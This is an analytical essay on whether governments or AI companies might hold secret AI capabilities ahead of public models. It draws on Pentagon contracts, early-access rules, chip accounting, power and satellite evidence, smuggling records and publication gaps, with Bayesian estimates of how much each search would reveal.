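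Outsiders can't easily tell how far the Pentagon's switch from Claude has gone. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that unnamed Pentagon officials said in August that close to 100% of the military systems that had used Claude for Government had moved to other models. A month later, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave a lower figure of about 90% for classified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The officials may have been counting different things.

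The Intercept had to sue to see the contracts for some of this work. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. Each company could earn up to $200 million for building prototypes with uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks.

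By Epoch AI's estimate, the $800 million that the four companies could earn at most would barely cover the hardware for GPT-4, a 2023 model. The deals therefore look too small to pay for a secret frontier model. But other contracts may exist, and for three of the four companies, The Intercept was still waiting for the documents on classified networks.

In one version of OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon sought models with "minimal refusal rates", which would seldom turn down a military request. OpenAI says this version was a draft and that it rejected the wording. Biddle (2026) points out in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that The Intercept had requested only final contracts. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then retracted this hours later. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*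 reports that the updated agreement still refers to mission-focused models, but officials redacted large parts of it.

Removing refusals changes what a model will do more than how capable it is. Outsiders could still underestimate the military version, because users can learn little about how well a public model could plan a cyberattack if it refuses to plan one.

The Pentagon has also discussed training companies' AI models on classified data, according to a March 2026 MIT Technology Review report that cited one unnamed defence official. Until now, these models could read classified files to answer questions but weren't trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an accredited data centre would hold a copy of the model and the classified data, which the government would continue to own. Company staff would see the data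 only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon would first try the method on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the opening of the original article. That article warns that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models, which would be a new security risk.

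Training like this would start from the company's existing model. Training on secret data might help it recognise a certain radar or interpret an agency's reports, and could make it much better than the public version at military analysis. At most other tasks it would probably stay close to the original. It could even fall behind the public version, because the company may release a new model within months and someone has to adapt each new version for classified use.

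An adapted model would give the government a lead in general AI only if the secret data improved the model's general ability or the government trained it with far more computing power than the company used. The reported plan doesn't mention either.

### Early access to company models

A government gets no lead over the public by buying released models, but it might get one through early access. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme for such access. Agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack and set a threshold score. The director of the NSA then decides which models cross it. A developer can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The order creates no mandatory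 licence or approval for new models.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. If the public gets it three months after the partners do, the government is up to four months ahead of the public.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a public event that his agency wants "access to all the models". He didn't say which models the NSA uses or whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* adds that his comments didn't establish that companies had started providing models through the scheme. The White House had told developers that the scheme wouldn't cover open-weight models.

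Early access lets some people learn about a model sooner but doesn't change when the model first exists. An NSA analyst who tests a model in June, a month before anyone else outside the company, knows something that survey respondents don't. But the company knew it first, and the government still hasn't built anything more capable than the company's models.

Government agencies have often received models later than the public. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July, and they reached federal customers in August through a service approved for government use. The Pentagon can be faster, though still behind paying customers. An anonymous official told the New York Times that it had integrated a version of Google's Gemini four days after the commercial release.

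### The case against a secret state lead

People who work on AI commonly think that no government has secretly built a more capable model than the best ones from companies. They argue that a secret project would need enormous computing capacity, scarce engineers and a lot of money, and that agencies with a better model of their own wouldn't be so eager to buy from companies.

Some of the evidence is on the record, including the June order, the released contracts and the statements by Kosiba and Michael. But the reports of the chip shortage, the $9 billion request and the NSA's use of Anthropic's latest models all come from unnamed officials.

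The computing argument is that agencies without enough chips to run other people's models are unlikely to have trained a better one. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), also a New York Times reprint, reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy chips for the spy agencies. Congress still had to agree, so the administration was redirecting $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. The shortage made it harder for the CIA and the NSA to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks.

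The agencies hadn't set aside enough money in earlier years for data centres that can house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. They couldn't use commercial data centres because classified systems run in physically separate buildings under stricter security. A White House spokesperson declined to discuss the shortage and complained of "unverified claims".

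However, these officials may know only about their agencies' ordinary computing. A separate project could have its own chips and might even be contributing to the shortage. Researchers would need estimates based on chip sales, power and buildings to judge whether anyone could hide so many chips.

The computing argument will also weaken if the agencies get the money. The $9 billion is more than eleven times Epoch AI's estimate of the hardware cost of GPT-4. The agencies want the chips for running models, but such chips can generally help train models too.

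The talent argument is that the people who know how to train frontier models mostly work at companies. The agencies have AI specialists, some of whom are advising a new task force covering the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. But The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which draws on a Politico report with three unnamed sources, describes their job as working out how to run Silicon Valley's models safely on the most secret networks. That requires much less expertise than building rival models.

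A government could use the companies' engineers instead of hiring its own. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that under the contracts company engineers work "in lockstep" with the department. A team with security clearances could in principle train a secret model while still on a company's payroll. The company would then have to spare some of its best people, and probably many of its chips, without rivals or most of its own staff working out why. This objection seems stronger to me than one based on a government laboratory that recruits from scratch, because the government wouldn't have to outcompete the companies for staff.

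A government that wanted a frontier model could afford one, and classified budgets already include large sums for AI. The New York Times reports that agencies including the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA have spent billions on AI. The work includes weapons that need less human control and tests of whether a hostile AI could break into military networks or crack nuclear codes.

A newspaper learned of a secret $9 billion request before Congress had approved it, which suggests that spending on this scale is hard to keep secret. But one leak doesn't show how often such requests leak, because outsiders don't hear about the requests that stay secret.

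The agencies' own behaviour is the best evidence. In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, to a limited group of users. The Pentagon had just banned its staff from using the company's products. A former official told the New York Times that "panic set in", and another said that doing without Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using it. The agency has been trying it out on the military's own networks and as a way to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

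Later, when the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's technology, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version. The agency would have had much less reason to panic if it had a better hacking model of its own.

Michael's comments also suggest that the government has no better model of its own. He called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, since that model might have fallen behind the frontier. That worry would make little sense if he knew of a better government model, but one might exist without his knowing. A government with a secret model might also keep buying commercial ones, either to hide what it has or because its own model is too expensive for routine work. And the NSA would want access to every company's models for security testing, whatever it had built itself.

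A rough calculation with Bayes' rule shows how much this objection matters. Suppose that, before considering this behaviour, someone puts the chance of a secret American lead at 5%. If there is no such lead, the chance that officials would fight this hard for Mythos might be 80%. If there is one and these officials know about it, the chance might be only 10%. Then

P(lead | behaviour) = (0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 0.7%

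If the buyers don't know about the lead, they would behave almost as if it didn't exist. Replacing the 10% with 75% gives a chance of 4.7%, barely lower than the original 5%. These inputs are guesses, but they show why buying from companies is strong evidence against a better model that the buyers know about and weak evidence against one they don't.

A project would be extremely hard to hide from the NSA's leaders. It would need a great many of the chips that the NSA itself was short of, and the NSA's director decides which models cross the hacking threshold in the June order. They might not learn of a better training method, but a complete frontier model would be much harder to hide, so the 5% is probably too high for a project they know nothing about.

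### Would China be easier to miss?

The same arguments apply to China, though there is much less evidence. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memos to the President* identified at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aimed at AGI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence concentrates on fundamental research and training talent, and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence draws heavily on cognitive science and neuroscience. According to the memo, the United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme, though that doesn't rule out a secret one.

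The project, a US policy group, wanted America to start several crash programmes of its own, including an AGI computing cluster on a military base, so it had a reason to stress Chinese ambition. Its evidence also concerns two institutes that announce their goals, neither of which is a military laboratory, so it shows little about what the Chinese armed forces may have built for their own use.

China's limited computing capacity is the strongest argument against a secret Chinese lead. American experts estimate that China is probably years behind in making advanced chips, and the United States bars exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. But Chinese buyers might get chips on the black market. Some American companies also concluded, after the Trump administration revoked an earlier rule, that they could sell advanced chips to Chinese firms operating abroad. Electricity would be less of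 an obstacle in China than in the United States. In 2022 China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours, and the United States generated 4,439.

The argument that a government lacks the talent and money to build a secret frontier model is weaker for China. The Special Competitive Studies Project thought that China might soon have more AI researchers and engineers than the United States. It also cites estimates that the Chinese government has pledged well over $100 billion to its chip industry since the mid-2010s. A state with these resources could plausibly try to build a secret frontier model, though this doesn't show that China has one.

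Chinese officials' behaviour is slight evidence that China is not secretly ahead. Evan Medeiros, a former official of the US National Security Council, says they recognise a gap in capability that may favour the United States and seem more interested in talks about AI than about nuclear arms control. A government that knew it was secretly ahead would have less reason to worry about such a gap. But, as in Washington, the officials who talk to foreigners may not know about every programme, and they might want talks for other reasons.

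American experts estimate that China's most advanced models are perhaps six months or less behind America's. With a six-month gap, a secret Chinese programme would have to be six months ahead of the models Chinese companies have released just to match the best public American models, and three and a half years ahead to lead the best public work anywhere by three years. If the experts based their estimate on public models, though, it can't show whether such a programme exists.

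China's chip shortage makes a secret Chinese lead less likely than an American one. But outsiders might take longer to discover a Chinese lead, because nobody can sue the Chinese military to obtain its AI contracts the way The Intercept sued the Pentagon.

### Models that companies keep back

AI companies certainly have models that the public can't use, because they have to build and test a model before they release it. A company can also announce a model and still keep it from most people, as Anthropic did with Mythos. It at first shared the model with only a small number of government agencies, banks and other firms in the United States and Britain. A survey respondent could have read about Mythos in April 2026, but probably couldn't have tried it.

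Governments can restrict access further. In June the Trump administration barred foreign citizens from using Anthropic's model, one of the most capable in existence. The ban covered some of the engineers who had developed the model, and the administration lifted it two weeks later without a public explanation. Many authors at the leading AI conferences aren't American, so a longer ban would have made the average survey respondent less well informed.

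The public dates give only a minimum for how long Anthropic kept Mythos from general users. It hadn't released the model more widely by 23 May, so even if the first partners got it on 30 April, they had it to themselves for more than three weeks. That excludes the earlier period when only Anthropic's staff could use it. Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months before an announcement covers that period, but it isn't a measurement of Mythos.

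Anthropic estimated that comparable tools could be widely available within six to 24 months. Adding Kokotajlo's three to nine months gives nine to 33 months between the first internal version of a capability like this and wide access to it. The short end looks more plausible because by August Defense One was already describing "a growing family of models with similar capabilities" from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, although a model can be introduced without being widely available.

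For most of those nine to 33 months, survey respondents would know that the capability existed, because the company had announced it. The lead is secret only for the three to nine months before the announcement. The months after the announcement mainly affect trend lines drawn from released models.

Companies also have more reason to disclose some models than others. A company that wants banks and government agencies to repair their software has to tell them what its model can do. It has less reason to disclose a model it uses only to speed up its own research, the kind that matters most for timelines. Even METR's report from inside Anthropic omitted the most important evidence from its public version.

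A company could also give a government a model it never intends to release. The government would then have a secret lead without having trained a model itself. Under the June order, a company offers early access before a planned release, but the order doesn't prevent it from cancelling the release afterwards. The lead might not last long, because other companies are working on similar models.

In the fixed-lead model, a three-year American lead moves the median date one week earlier at the Mythos calculation's lower probability, 0.7%, and seven weeks earlier at its higher one, 4.7%. Company delays are close to certain, so they move the date earlier by their full length, three to nine months.

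## Estimating hidden AI work from chips, power and buildings

A government can classify a project's budget and forbid its staff to publish, but training a large AI model still takes chips, electricity and a building. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips and look for signs of the other two. Chip accounting starts with all the AI chips that manufacturers have produced and subtracts those with known owners:

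unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips traced to owners

If both numbers are right, a hidden programme that owns its chips can't have more than the unaccounted number.

Estimating hidden AI work from chips works only if nobody is making comparable chips in secret, which is a safe assumption for now. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that a secret factory able to make frontier AI chips would be too big and complex to build today.

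### The chip balance

In a July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examined where enforcement of an international AI agreement would fail first. They estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips, of which 15.7 million have a known owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that more work could trace much of this remainder, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for. They don't show how they reach that lower figure, so it is a judgement.

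The numbers come from Epoch AI, and the "chips" appear to be H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts each chip by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an Nvidia H100, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The ownership data run to the end of 2025.

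Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership figures shows that it estimated who owns the 15.7 million "traced" chips mostly from revenue, rather than by following the chips to their buildings. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half between them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's reported spending on equipment.

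The total is also an estimate, because, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data notes, chip companies mostly don't disclose exact sales. An error of 5% in the total would be about a million H100-equivalents, as much as Koopmanschap and Barten think may stay unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that until April the "other" group was about a million too high because Epoch AI hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't date their copy of the data, so their 4.5 million may include this mistake.

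Much of the remainder has an ordinary explanation. Dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips in it. Tesla alone has reported the equivalent of 120,000 H100s. Some chips are probably still at server assemblers, because Epoch AI counts them as soon as the manufacturer books the sale.

Even a perfect chip balance couldn't rule out secret work, because it shows who owns chips, not how they are used. A company could train a secret model for a government on chips that Epoch AI has correctly assigned to that company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use, but it combines research, training and the running of finished models, so the estimate wouldn't reveal a single undisclosed training run.

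### What a million chips could train

The size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, is

number of chips × peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Suppose a training run achieves 40% of that for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Then 100,000 H100s give

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

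and a million give about 3 × 10²⁷. These figures could be twice as high. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database rates an H100 at nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which it believes most frontier training runs use.

AI companies seldom say how much computation went into their closed models, so it is hard to compare these totals with those of the leading models of 2026. Chip holdings allow a rougher comparison. At the end of 2025 the two large data centres of xAI, a leading developer, together held about 550,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden programme with a million would have had almost twice as many. Its 90-day run would also use three times 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in the proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

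The global chip balance therefore can't rule out a hidden training run as large as those of the leading companies. It gives only a worst case, in which every unaccounted-for chip belongs to the same secret programme. Outsiders have to look for the facility that would house them to find out whether that case is realistic.

### Electricity

By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 130 megawatts (MW). Networking and other computing equipment raise this to about 147 MW. Epoch AI puts cooling and other building overheads at a further 20 to 50%, which brings the whole facility to about 180 to 220 MW.

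A million H100s would need ten times as much power. The largest sites in Epoch AI's database have a power capacity of just over 1,000 MW, so a single facility with a million H100s would be one of the biggest data centres in the world. Nvidia's newer B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s and uses 2,080 watts, which cuts the power needed for the same amount of computing by more than 40%. The facility would still need over 800 MW before cooling.

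Electricity companies can look for this kind of demand in their records. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chemical plants, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some of them as large as 500 MW. A utility would notice a new customer that used 150 MW, but its meters wouldn't show whether the customer was training AI.

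There are many more candidate buildings at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. The estimate for those above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000 data centres. The first range is probably too low, because it misses many company-run and Chinese facilities. Utilities hold the power records, and a foreign government could tell its utilities not to share them. These records are more useful for checking a building that someone already suspects than for finding one.

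### Images from above

Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's permission. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Repeated images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Close-ups let analysts count the cooling fans and estimate how much computing equipment the building can hold.

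Estimating a data centre's capacity from its cooling equipment can be surprisingly accurate. Epoch AI measured seven cooling towers at a Google data centre in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit document. It expects 80% of its estimates of the power a site's computing equipment can draw to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But the method fails badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

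Cooling also determines the smallest facility that outsiders can recognise. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs large water-cooled equipment but only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. Searching for any cooling tower would still produce many false alarms, because 3% of a million buildings is 30,000. Analysts therefore have to distinguish a large array on the ground from an ordinary rooftop unit.

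Koopmanschap and Barten rate how detectable hidden AI work would be at four sizes. The table combines their descriptions with the 90-day calculation above. It uses their round figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, which is lower than Epoch AI's.

| H100-equivalents | Power | 90-day training run | Satellite images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Detectable unless someone conceals the site, which would be difficult | Conspicuous, but some factories and cryptocurrency mines use as much |
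| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Mostly detectable unless someone conceals the site | Visible to the utility, but similar to many other large users |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Hard, because hospitals and hotels have the same cooling units | Similar to a large hospital or cold store |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Nothing distinctive | Nothing distinctive |

The 10 MW limit comes from one open-source experiment. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images, and it found every one in his sample above 10 MW. It missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may well do better with sharper images. Some data centres above 10 MW may also be missed. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, yet can hold tens of thousands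 of AI chips, which probably draw well over 10 MW.

Infrared images show heat, so they can help distinguish a working data centre from an empty or unfinished one. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this purpose. But drones need access to the airspace, which a government hiding AI work could refuse. Koopmanschap and Barten group infrared satellite images with ordinary ones and don't give a separate size limit for them.

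Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they stress that this range is very uncertain. Even the upper end is less than a fifth of what xAI had at the end of 2025. Such a facility could still train a serious model, but it would be poorly suited to gaining a lead through sheer computing power.

A government might not need to hide a data centre to hide the AI work inside it. Satellite images can show that a site is a data centre without showing who is using it or for what. Epoch AI often can't tell which AI company rents a given site, even when it knows the owner and has a good estimate of the capacity.

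### Supplier and customs records

Chip sales, deliveries and imports also create records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers have taken into China despite US export controls, using court cases and press investigations based partly on such records.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site that nobody inspected. Epoch AI's model allows for none of them having reached China.

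Records can reveal chip transfers of any size, whereas satellite images have a minimum detectable size. Epoch AI's list of cases ranges from about 80,000 chips, which US prosecutors say employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted, down to six chips in a case involving a college student. The method's main limit is that many transfers may never be discovered. The alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI guesses that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar. After allowing for false allegations and adding evidence from Chinese resellers, it estimates a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

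Sellers' claims are weaker evidence than shipping records. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces in a search it didn't claim was complete. The stock that sellers mentioned implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may advertise chips they don't have, or two sellers may advertise the same ones.

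The 1.12 million H100-equivalents in the study's Chinese group appear to leave out smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips brings the total to almost 1.8 million. Epoch AI doesn't divide the Chinese total between individual owners, so a Chinese state programme could hold a large number of chips without being listed as an owner. It is unlikely to hold most of the smuggled chips, though, because many seem to reach separate buyers in small lots. One vendor described orders of 200 or 300 chips.

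Proposals for international agreements tend to rely on chip records more than on satellite images. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips through the supply chain because secret data centres may be hard to detect and several sites can increasingly work together as one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as one of the less robust supplements to methods such as attaching monitoring devices to chips. That ranking makes sense for governments that have agreed to inspections. A forecaster studying a secret programme can't attach devices to its chips, so satellite images and leaked or published records are often the best evidence available.

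### How much of the world has anyone mapped?

Epoch AI's public database of AI data centres covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate. Coverage has improved quickly from the 15% located by an earlier version, which Koopmanschap and Barten used. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites for September 2026.

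The half missing from Epoch AI's data is mostly not secret. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and says it may miss many facilities under 100 MW. Private companies may have mapped more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, also uses satellite images but sells its results instead of publishing them.

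Even so, the gap is very large compared with the chip balance. If Epoch AI's database misses 54% of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, it has no location for about 11 million. Most of these have a known owner, such as Google, but researchers can't use satellite images to check what surrounds a chip if they don't know where it is. They also may not be able to match an unfamiliar data centre to an owner.

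Outsiders can still estimate the computing capacity of Chinese sites if they know where the sites are. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, estimating that the site had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The report provides little evidence about how many other Chinese sites nobody has examined.

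### What a failed search is worth

If analysts search for a hidden facility and find nothing, the chance that it exists should fall, by an amount that depends on how good the search was. Let p be the probability that the facility exists before the search, and d the probability that the search would find it if it did. A facility that exists and escapes detection has a probability of p(1 − d). The probability of finding nothing at all is 1 − pd, assuming that analysts eventually dismiss every false alarm. So after a failed search

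P(facility exists | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With a p of 5% and a d of 80%, this is 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1%.

| Chance that the search would find the facility (d) | A 5% probability becomes | A 20% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 16.7% |
| 46% | 2.8% | 11.9% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The 46% row is roughly the upper limit for Epoch AI's database alone, if a secret facility were as easy to find as an average one. A secret facility would probably be harder to find, because Epoch AI finds many of its sites through company announcements and the news. Someone would also have to recognise that the data centre housed a secret programme. The true d for public data is therefore likely to be well below 46%, and the absence of a hidden programme from that data is only weak evidence against one. An intelligence agency that combined images, power records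 and informants might reach 80% for a large site, but would be unlikely to publish the result.

Using two methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If images and power records each had an 80% chance of finding a facility, and their failures were independent, both would miss it only 4% of the time. Finding nothing with either method would then lower a 5% probability that a facility exists to 0.2%. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, but both get worse as facilities get smaller, so when one misses a site, the other is more likely to miss it too.

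A failed search also makes any remaining hidden facility more likely to be small. Suppose the initial 5% is split evenly between the chance of a large site, which a search would find 90% of the time, and the chance of a small one, which it would find 10% of the time. After the search fails, the total is about 2.6%, and nine-tenths of that is the chance of a small site. Small sites may also matter more in future, since better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

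A physical search can provide evidence about a secret American lead even if the officials who buy companies' models don't know about it. In that case, their eagerness to buy lowers the probability of such a lead only from 5% to 4.7%. A search that had an 80% chance of finding the programme's facility but found nothing would lower it further, to about 1%. In the fixed-lead model, a three-year lead would then move the median date for HLMI about a week and a half earlier instead of seven weeks. This reduction applies only to a programme that needs a facility large enough to find. A team with a better training method and a few hundred chips could work in a building that looks like an ordinary office from above.

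## Estimating hidden AI work from papers, staff, budgets and contracts

A team too small to show up in satellite images still needs people, money and suppliers, and these leave records. Outsiders can search the records for signs of a secret programme, such as a scientist who stops publishing or a contract with no clear purpose. But every such sign also has ordinary causes.

A sign is informative only if it appears more often when there is a secret programme than when there isn't. The likelihood ratio measures this:

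R = P(sign | secret programme) / P(sign | no secret programme)

To update a probability, an analyst turns it into odds, multiplies the odds by R and turns the result back into a probability. For example, 5% is odds of 1 to 19. A sign with an R of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%. A sign that is equally common with and without a secret programme has an R of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

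### Papers that stop appearing

The oldest documentary method is to list the people who regularly publish on a subject, work out how many papers they normally produce, and look for a drop that nothing else explains.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov informally used published papers to detect hidden research during the Second World War. He knew the field well, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without a neutron striking them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he kept trying to follow uranium research while serving as a lieutenant in an air force squadron. Foreign journals had regularly published articles on the subject before the war, but now they published none. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb.

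In 1942 Flerov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, under whom he had worked, and enclosed pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov didn't reply, so Flerov wrote to Stalin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

Flerov was right that the work was secret, but he couldn't tell from the missing papers how far it had got. The Manhattan Project didn't achieve a chain reaction until December 1942. The Soviet government doesn't seem to have relied on the missing papers alone. According to the archive summary of a letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, after prodding from his scientists and after receiving intelligence reports about the British and American work.

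Flerov's reasoning would have misled an American who noticed that Soviet papers were missing. According to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, many Soviet fission researchers had joined the army, the leading research centres had moved east and the work had stopped.

Still, the silence was a fairly strong sign in 1942. Only a small group of physicists worked on fission, they had been eager to publish, and no company had a product to protect. Suppose there was a 90% chance that they would stop publishing if governments were building a bomb and a 10% chance otherwise. R is then 9, which would raise the probability of a bomb project from 5% to 32%.

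In AI, commercial secrecy makes a halt in publishing a much weaker sign of a secret state programme. A company that publishes its training methods helps its competitors, so its researchers may stop publishing whether or not a government is involved. If the chance that they stop is 90% with a secret programme and 60% without one, the ratio of the two, R, is only 1.5, and a 5% probability that a programme exists rises to about 7%.

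Commercial secrecy is enough to explain why a company stops publishing while it keeps releasing better products. It would be much more suspicious if university groups in several countries, with nothing to sell, all stopped publishing on the same promising line of research within a year. That would be closer to the disappearance of nuclear fission papers that Flerov noticed.

### Catalogues of AGI projects

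Researchers can try to list every project in the field instead of looking for missing papers. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, has done this twice for projects that aim to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72, spread across 37 countries.

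Both catalogues used only published information. The GCRI team searched the web and academic databases for keywords, read through the main AGI journal and conference proceedings, and followed up whatever these mentioned. For the second catalogue, they also used Crunchbase (a database of companies), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers. They counted a project as active if there was any public sign of work on it from the previous three years.

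Most of the growth between the two catalogues came from better searching, which turned up 26 of the 39 projects that weren't in the first. Fitzgerald and colleagues also recounted the projects active in 2017 and found at least 70, so the first catalogue had missed 25 of them. Six of the 25 hadn't been publicly visible at the time, but the other 19 could presumably have been found.

These six projects are the closest either catalogue comes to measuring hidden work. Their websites appeared after 2017, but the sites or other project information showed that the work had begun earlier. Some may have kept quiet while developing a product, and others may have been slow to set up a website. Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that about six active projects were also not yet visible in 2020. That estimate leaves out any programme that never becomes public.

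Nine of the 72 projects had identifiable military connections, only two clearly had none, and the team couldn't tell for the other 61. The team defined military connections broadly, so a university group with a basic research grant from a military agency counted, and most of the nine were roughly of this kind. The main exceptions were Cyc, which had worked for US defence agencies on topics such as terrorism analysis, and Soar, whose affiliated company advertised military applications. Two Chinese projects had collaborated with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences.

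In their catalogue, Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes in 2020. They add that one or more might still be doing so, that such information might be classified, and that secret programmes are beyond the scope of their paper.

The catalogue also left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. There was too much deep learning research to survey project by project. This gap matters more now because today's frontier models came out of deep learning. A military laboratory could have published such work openly and still not have been listed. The team also searched mainly in English.

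The first catalogue found 45 of at least 70 projects, or 64%, and few of those were run by people trying to hide them. The chance of finding a classified project must be far lower. If that chance is 5%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability that a secret programme exists only from 5% to 4.8%, using the non-detection formula applied to data centres.

### People who drop out of sight

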